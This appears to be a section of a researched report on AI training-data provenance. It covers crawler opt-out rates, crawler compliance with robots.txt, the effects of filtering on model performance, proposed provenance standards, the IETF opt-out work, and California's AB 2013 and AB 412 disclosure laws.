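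Blocking is still uncommon among ordinary websites. Lawenda found opt-out rates from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic, counting newer signals as well as robots.txt. These rates are probably too low, because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl, which seldom records a site that blocks it. In a random sample from Slovakia's domain registry, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. The initiative largely avoided this problem because its corpora mostly predate the blocks. A fresh sample from a recent crawl would miss many of the sites that opt out.

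Counts of how many sites name a crawler are less informative, because site owners name crawlers both to block them and to let them in. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found several AI crawlers named in the robots.txt files of more than 560,000 sites. According to *terms.txt* (2026), GPTBot is both the AI crawler that sites most often block and the one they most often explicitly allow.

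Longpre and colleagues also predicted that blocking would change the mix of available text, and later evidence partly supports them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of news outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, against 3.7% of those rated low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports a similar gap. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the broader corpus behind FineWeb-Edu, the share of tokens from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, though the share was already tiny and other changes in crawling could have contributed to the fall. But the proportion of FineWeb text that scored well for educational quality rose, from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

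### Whether crawlers obey

A robots.txt block keeps text out of a crawl only if the crawler's operator respects it. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested compliance on a busy university website by posting increasingly strict files for two weeks each. The last file barred all crawlers except eight, mostly from search engines. The researchers measured how many of each crawler's requests went to robots.txt, the only file that a barred crawler was still allowed to fetch.

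GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Amazon's crawler complied fully. The compliance rate was 20% for Perplexity's crawler, 4% for Apple's and 3% for ByteDance's Bytespider. Apple's result may be misleading. According to Apple's documentation, Applebot follows Googlebot's rules if a robots.txt file names Googlebot but not Applebot, and the test file allowed Googlebot. On sites run by Liu and colleagues, Applebot did obey, as did the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Common Crawl, but Bytespider did not.

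GPTBot complied less often when the university's file left one directory open and closed the rest, with only about 30% of its requests following the rules. A full block therefore seems more reliable than a partial one, at least for this crawler, though all of Kim and colleagues' results on strict rules come from one website.

Both tests identify crawlers by the names they give. An impostor can use a well-known name and make a compliant crawler appear noncompliant, and a company can collect pages with software that gives no name. The tests also don't show what a company trains on, since it can get the same text from an archive or another website. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company had accessed its site more than 100,000 times after saying it had stopped, according to PPC Land's *Czech publishers get new robots.txt shield against AI scrapers*. In February 2026 Anthropic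 described how its three crawlers respond to robots.txt. Neither the allegation nor the policy shows how often such access happens.

### What models lose

Fan and colleagues tested how respecting every block would affect a model's performance. They trained two language models on 100 billion tokens each, one from all of FineWeb-Edu and the other from the version without blocked sites. Both models had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Across ten general tests, the unfiltered model averaged 42.5% and the filtered one 42.8%. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers from the training data, the average was 42.6%.

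Republication probably explains part of this. Passages matching New York Times articles appeared in 0.354% of documents in the full corpus and still appeared in 0.267% after filtering, often because other sites had copied them. A block on the newspaper's own site therefore protects only some of its text, and developers lose less than they would if no other site had copied it.

Medicine was the main exception. The researchers restored the blocked medical sites to a filtered model's training data for the final stage of a longer run, which totaled 1.7 trillion tokens. The model's score on questions from biomedical research rose from 61.4% to 63.0%, and its score on a set of health and science claims rose from 44.5% to 46.9%. In the shorter run, the biomedical score did not improve. These are small differences between single training runs. On one general test, the filtered model beat the unfiltered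 one by more than five points, which is hard to explain except as noise.

The experiment also doesn't measure the effect that most worried Longpre and colleagues, who argued that restrictions would interfere with building better models from ever more data. Fan and colleagues trained both models on the same number of tokens, so the comparison measures the effect of losing particular content, not of having less data. A developer who has already used most of the available text could not replace the blocked 8% with other text.

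Larger models have also been trained on permitted data. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models whose training data excludes text from sites that had since blocked popular AI crawlers, even if Common Crawl had collected it before the block. English lost more tokens than the other languages. Apertus shows that developers can apply crawler blocks retroactively at scale, but there is no comparison model trained on the unfiltered data to show how the filtering affected performance.

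## What the audits have contributed to standards and law

Many of the gaps the audits found exist because no single record holds a dataset's licence, its sources' terms and its creators' wishes. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the tools that cover parts of this problem and concluded that nobody had built a complete system.

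Authenticity tools help people check where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it. The best known is C2PA, a specification from Adobe, Microsoft and dozens of other companies. It describes how to embed cryptographic information in images, video and audio so that people can detect tampering. This information doesn't cover privacy, bias or copyright, and the method suits single files better than datasets compiled from many sources. Watermarks can identify AI output, but people can remove them, especially from text.

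The main consent tool is robots.txt, which can't express a condition such as allowing only non-commercial, open-source models to train on the text. Several groups have proposed additions such as ai.txt and learners.txt, but none had been widely adopted by 2024. The company Spawning runs a Do Not Train Registry that collects preferences from creators themselves rather than from the websites that host their work. The registry takes more work to run because somebody has to compile the preferences one by one.

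For provenance, datasheets and similar documents hold much more detail, but creators fill them in unevenly.

The researchers compare seven kinds of tool by the media and amount of data they cover, and by whether users can verify the information, search it, add new types of information and credit sources. Three of the seven are libraries of data. Common Crawl is accurate and covers much of the web, but records little about each page. Hugging Face covers a huge number of datasets, but its users write the descriptions, which are often wrong. The initiative's own library is detailed and accurate but small, because experts have to do the work by hand. The researchers were assessing their own project, though they are open about its main weakness.

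They do not write a new standard. Instead, they list what a shared one would have to record if it were to join up the existing tools:

- whether the data is authentic, and which websites or earlier datasets it came from
- who or what created it, by what method and when
- which uses and users the creators agreed to
- any copyright, terms of service and regulations that apply
- whether it contains private or offensive material
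- its format, size and quality
- who added or changed each part of the record

The record would have to work for any medium. When datasets are combined, software would have to be able to merge their records, for example to work out which licence conditions apply to the combined dataset. The initiative's Data Provenance Cards already do some of this for the datasets it has annotated.

Longpre and colleagues ask data creators to document their sources, processing and consent conditions. They ask AI developers to publish the provenance of their training data, or at least aggregate statistics where they have a good business reason for secrecy. They also ask policymakers to require standardised documentation, pay for shared infrastructure and consider a safe harbour (legal protection for companies that disclose). Without one, a company that names its sources makes it easier for copyright holders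 to sue.

### A dataset repackaged twice

Suppose a university lab writes questions about Wikipedia articles and releases them under CC BY-SA. A second group translates the questions and states the translation's licence only on a project page, which later goes offline. A company then adds the translation to a collection and labels the whole collection Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence. A developer who downloads the collection sees only the Apache label.

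For the full record to survive, the lab would have to publish its licence and sources in a form that software can read. The translators would have to link to the lab's record, describe their changes and store their own licence with the data. The company would have to keep both entries when it built the collection, and the hosting site would have to log any edits. The developer's software could then follow the links back and flag the conflict between share-alike and the Apache label.

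If the translators never stored their licence with the data, a link to the lab would still lead the developer to the original CC BY-SA terms, but not to permission for the translation. Share-alike required the translators to release their version on the same terms, but the developer can't be sure that they did. Someone would have to find and ask the translators, and if they didn't answer, the correct entry would be "unspecified".

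The standard could therefore prevent this kind of loss but not repair it. It also depends heavily on the translators, who gain little from the extra work. Longpre and colleagues suggest that conferences and journals could require provenance information before they publish a paper, which would give academic translators a reason to provide it. They also want a consortium to promote one standard, as the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) did for the web. They warn that an overly demanding standard could burden small developers and favour large companies.

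### Where the work appears in official documents

The initiative has presented evidence to an internet standards body, which later published a report citing it. There is no good evidence that any rule or technical standard has adopted one of the initiative's proposals.

In September 2024, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee concerned with the internet's long-term design, held a workshop on AI crawlers in Washington. *Consent in Crisis*, by Longpre and colleagues, is among the papers in the workshop's public records, and Longpre attended for the initiative.

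The official citation came in May 2026, when the board published *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026). The report cites the study as research indicating that publishers increasingly restrict AI crawlers, "reducing the availability of data to AI". It is right about the trend, but its claim is somewhat broader than the evidence. Its list of controls includes paywalls and blocks on particular network addresses, while the study's headline trends cover robots.txt and terms of service. A robots.txt rule also reduces the supply of data only to crawlers that obey it. The citation is not an endorsement by the board, because the report records what participants said. At least one AI company at the workshop was unworried and said that there were "plenty of tokens available".

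Another workshop paper, *Managing exposure of web content to AI systems*, sent from a W3C address, does use a number from the audit. It gives the share of sources that disallow AI crawlers as "28% of most actively maintained source of the C4 crawl". The figure is a share of tokens from large sites that fully block at least one of the organisations studied, but a reader could easily take it for a share of websites that block all AI crawlers. The paper is one participant's submission, so it isn't an official use of the figure.

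The evidence of the audits' influence is weaker for other documents. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a panel of experts wrote for governments, states that crawling restrictions make "the highest quality, well-maintained data" less available, especially to organisations with less money. This closely resembles the argument in *Consent in Crisis*, but that does not establish that the claim came from there. The audit would also support only part of the claim. It found more blocking among the sites with the most text, which are not necessarily the best, and it did not measure whether poorer organisations lost more data.

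The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) cites Longpre in its technical background, but for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* rather than the audits. The Office uses the study to support its points that older text can make models worse at modern language tasks and that some readily available sources contain biased or toxic material. Both points concern how data affects a model, so the citation isn't evidence that the licence or website audits influenced the Office's view of copyright.

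No comparable evidence connects the audits to the EU's template for training-data summaries, its code of practice for general-purpose AI, or the UK and US consultations on AI and copyright. A British government official attended the 2024 workshop, which shows only that the findings could have reached the official's department. The position paper cites the EU AI Act's disclosure rules as a reason to develop a standard, so the EU did not get the idea of requiring disclosure from the paper.

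### Opt-out standards after the workshop

Participants in the workshop agreed that both publishers and AI companies were worse off without a common opt-out. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, then set up a working group called AI Preferences. According to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026), the group's work also grew partly out of the drafting of the EU code. Companies that sign the code promise to respect preferences that websites express in machine-readable form.

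The group has adopted two drafts, one defining terms such as "AI training" and another explaining how to state preferences in robots.txt. By November 2026 it had nearly settled the definition of training and mostly agreed on one for search. It was still arguing over what to call the ways AI systems use web pages after training, such as looking something up to answer a question.

In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a separate proposal by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. Under the proposal, a website owner would put a code for a purpose, such as AI training, on the line of robots.txt that normally names a crawler. The rest of the file would work as before. The owner could then refuse training by every crawler with a few lines, which would help with a problem seen in the web audit, where many owners blocked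 OpenAI but missed its competitors.

The proposal has no official standing at the IETF, which receives more than 1,000 such individual drafts a year. Cooper points out that the four companies could still make it the usual method, since all have committed to supporting it by 2027. It has no matching code for search, so a site owner can't use it to allow search and refuse training in one place. If it spreads, anyone repeating the initiative's web study will need a new counting rule, because a site could refuse all AI training without naming any crawlers.

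These proposals are much simpler than the preferences described in the position paper, for a technical reason. Nottingham and Krishnan explain that a model draws on everything it has learned whenever it answers, so a company cannot apply a condition such as "no military uses" to one author's text after training. The company would have to leave the text out or train a separate model for each combination of conditions. Workshop participants generally agreed that a complex set of terms was unlikely to succeed.

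They also left registries, enforcement, and audit or transparency mechanisms out of the initial work. The first standards may therefore let an owner refuse training without providing a way to check whether a company complied. The position paper's proposal for a record that outsiders can verify would need this kind of checking.

### What developers must now publish

California's AB 2013 has required developers since January 2026 to post a summary of their training data before they offer a generative AI system to the public. It covers systems released since 2022, including free ones, and has no exemption for small companies or open models. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists what the law's 12 topics cover, including:

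- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how many data points they contain
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information
- how the developer cleaned or processed them, and why
- when the developer collected the data and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The law has no penalties of its own. The state would probably enforce it through California's general law on unfair competition.

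The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on, and a California law requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Neither law requires the kind of tracing the initiative does. The initiative's audit entry for SQuAD records that Stanford made the dataset, that its text came from Wikipedia, and that a share-alike condition applies. OpenAI's California disclosure groups its data into public internet sources, licensed data from third parties, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, so readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI trained on SQuAD.

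AB 2013 also covers the private data behind commercial models, which the audits can't examine. The summaries published so far resemble the aggregate statistics that the position paper accepts as a minimum. A California Assembly committee was already analysing AB 2013 in April 2024, the month the paper came out, so the similarity isn't evidence that the paper influenced the law. The law omits the safe harbour that the paper suggests, so a company that gives more detail still risks helping someone sue it.

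### xAI's challenge

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013. It has since become SpaceXAI, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The company argues that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. It also argues that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to an unconstitutional taking of property. Even a partial list of sources, it claims, could show rivals what data to collect.

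California replies that the summaries are factual product information, like other disclosures states require of businesses, and that xAI hasn't identified any specific secret it would have to publish. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* announces a brief supporting the state on the First Amendment claim.

In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case against it proceeds. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on 18 November. One of the judges asked the state's lawyer where the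 state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI reports that the court had not ruled by 28 November and that developers still have to publish their summaries in the meantime. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so a ruling would not necessarily settle whether the law is constitutional.

The trade-secret claim looks weak as long as California accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's. It would be stronger if the state demanded a list of datasets, the disclosure auditors would find most useful. The speech claim could have wider effects. xAI wants the courts to apply the more lenient test for compelled disclosures only to rules against misleading advertising, or only to speech that proposes a sale. LawAI, a legal research group, warns that this reasoning would cast doubt on many other AI transparency rules, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

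### Whether anyone can list the copyrighted works

Another California bill, AB 412, is meant to let copyright holders find out whether a company trained on their particular works. It stalled in 2025 and came back in 2026. Mullin (2026) sets out the objections of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, in *California’s AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*, which Techdirt republished. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works that developers could check their data against. Some owners can register a work, such as proprietary software, without making a sample public. A story posted on a forum may not show who wrote it or whether anyone registered it.

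This is a strong objection to any law that requires developers to identify every copyrighted work themselves. The audits had a similar limit, since they recorded the licences that dataset creators reported but not who owned the underlying text.

The version of the bill dated 11 June 2026, a week after Mullin's article, largely avoids the problem by having the copyright owner start the process. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) explains that the owner would send the developer proof of identity and the works' registration numbers, so the developer would not need a list of every copyrighted work in existence. The developer would then have 30 days to search its training data for substantially similar copies and send back a list of any it found. The committee's digest still describes a general duty to document copyrighted works, but the provisions it sets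 out begin with the owner's request.

A registration number does not contain the work, however, so a developer can't search for unpublished software without a copy or a digital fingerprint. The bill lets developers ask for further information they reasonably need, but owners don't have to send a copy in a form suitable for training. For published books, songs and images, the search seems feasible, though expensive. A developer could use good provenance records to decide where to look first, but the records would not replace the search, because other websites often copy text without permission.

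EFF's *Oppose letter on A.B. 412* (2026) argues that the bill would burden independent programmers who modify existing models, and so entrench large companies that can afford to comply. The June version of the bill exempts models trained only on freely available public datasets, which protects some open projects, and asks developers to search only the data and records they hold. A programmer who adapts somebody else's model might therefore have little to search. But a model trained on even one private dataset would lose the exemption, and owners could seek $1,000 for each day an answer was late. The bill's author had agreed to give developers 30 days to correct a violation before an owner could sue.

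### Whether lists hide the decisions

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that more detailed lists would be enough. People build datasets through trial and error, then describe the process as if it had been orderly. A list can show that a company used web pages but not why it chose them, what it threw away or who could have objected. Orr gives the example of AI companies' own crawlers. Outsiders don't know how these crawlers find and prioritise pages, although research on other crawlers shows that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites.

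The criticism also applies to the standard that Longpre and colleagues propose. Each dataset's record would include the method used to create the dataset and the name of each person who edited the record, but would have no separate entry for why the creators made their choices. Datasheets include a question about why a dataset exists, but the dataset's creators answer it themselves.

Even so, people usually need to know what is in a dataset before they can question the decisions behind it. The initiative needed only lists of sources and creators to find that North American and European organisations produce most of the data in languages of the Global South. Outsiders can also check a list of sources against the data when the data is public, but they would mostly have to trust a company's account of its motives. Orr's argument is a good reason to ask for more than a list, especially about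 filtering, because the discarded material leaves no trace in the finished dataset. Lists still seem worth asking for, since the summaries that companies publish under AB 2013 rarely give even that much detail.
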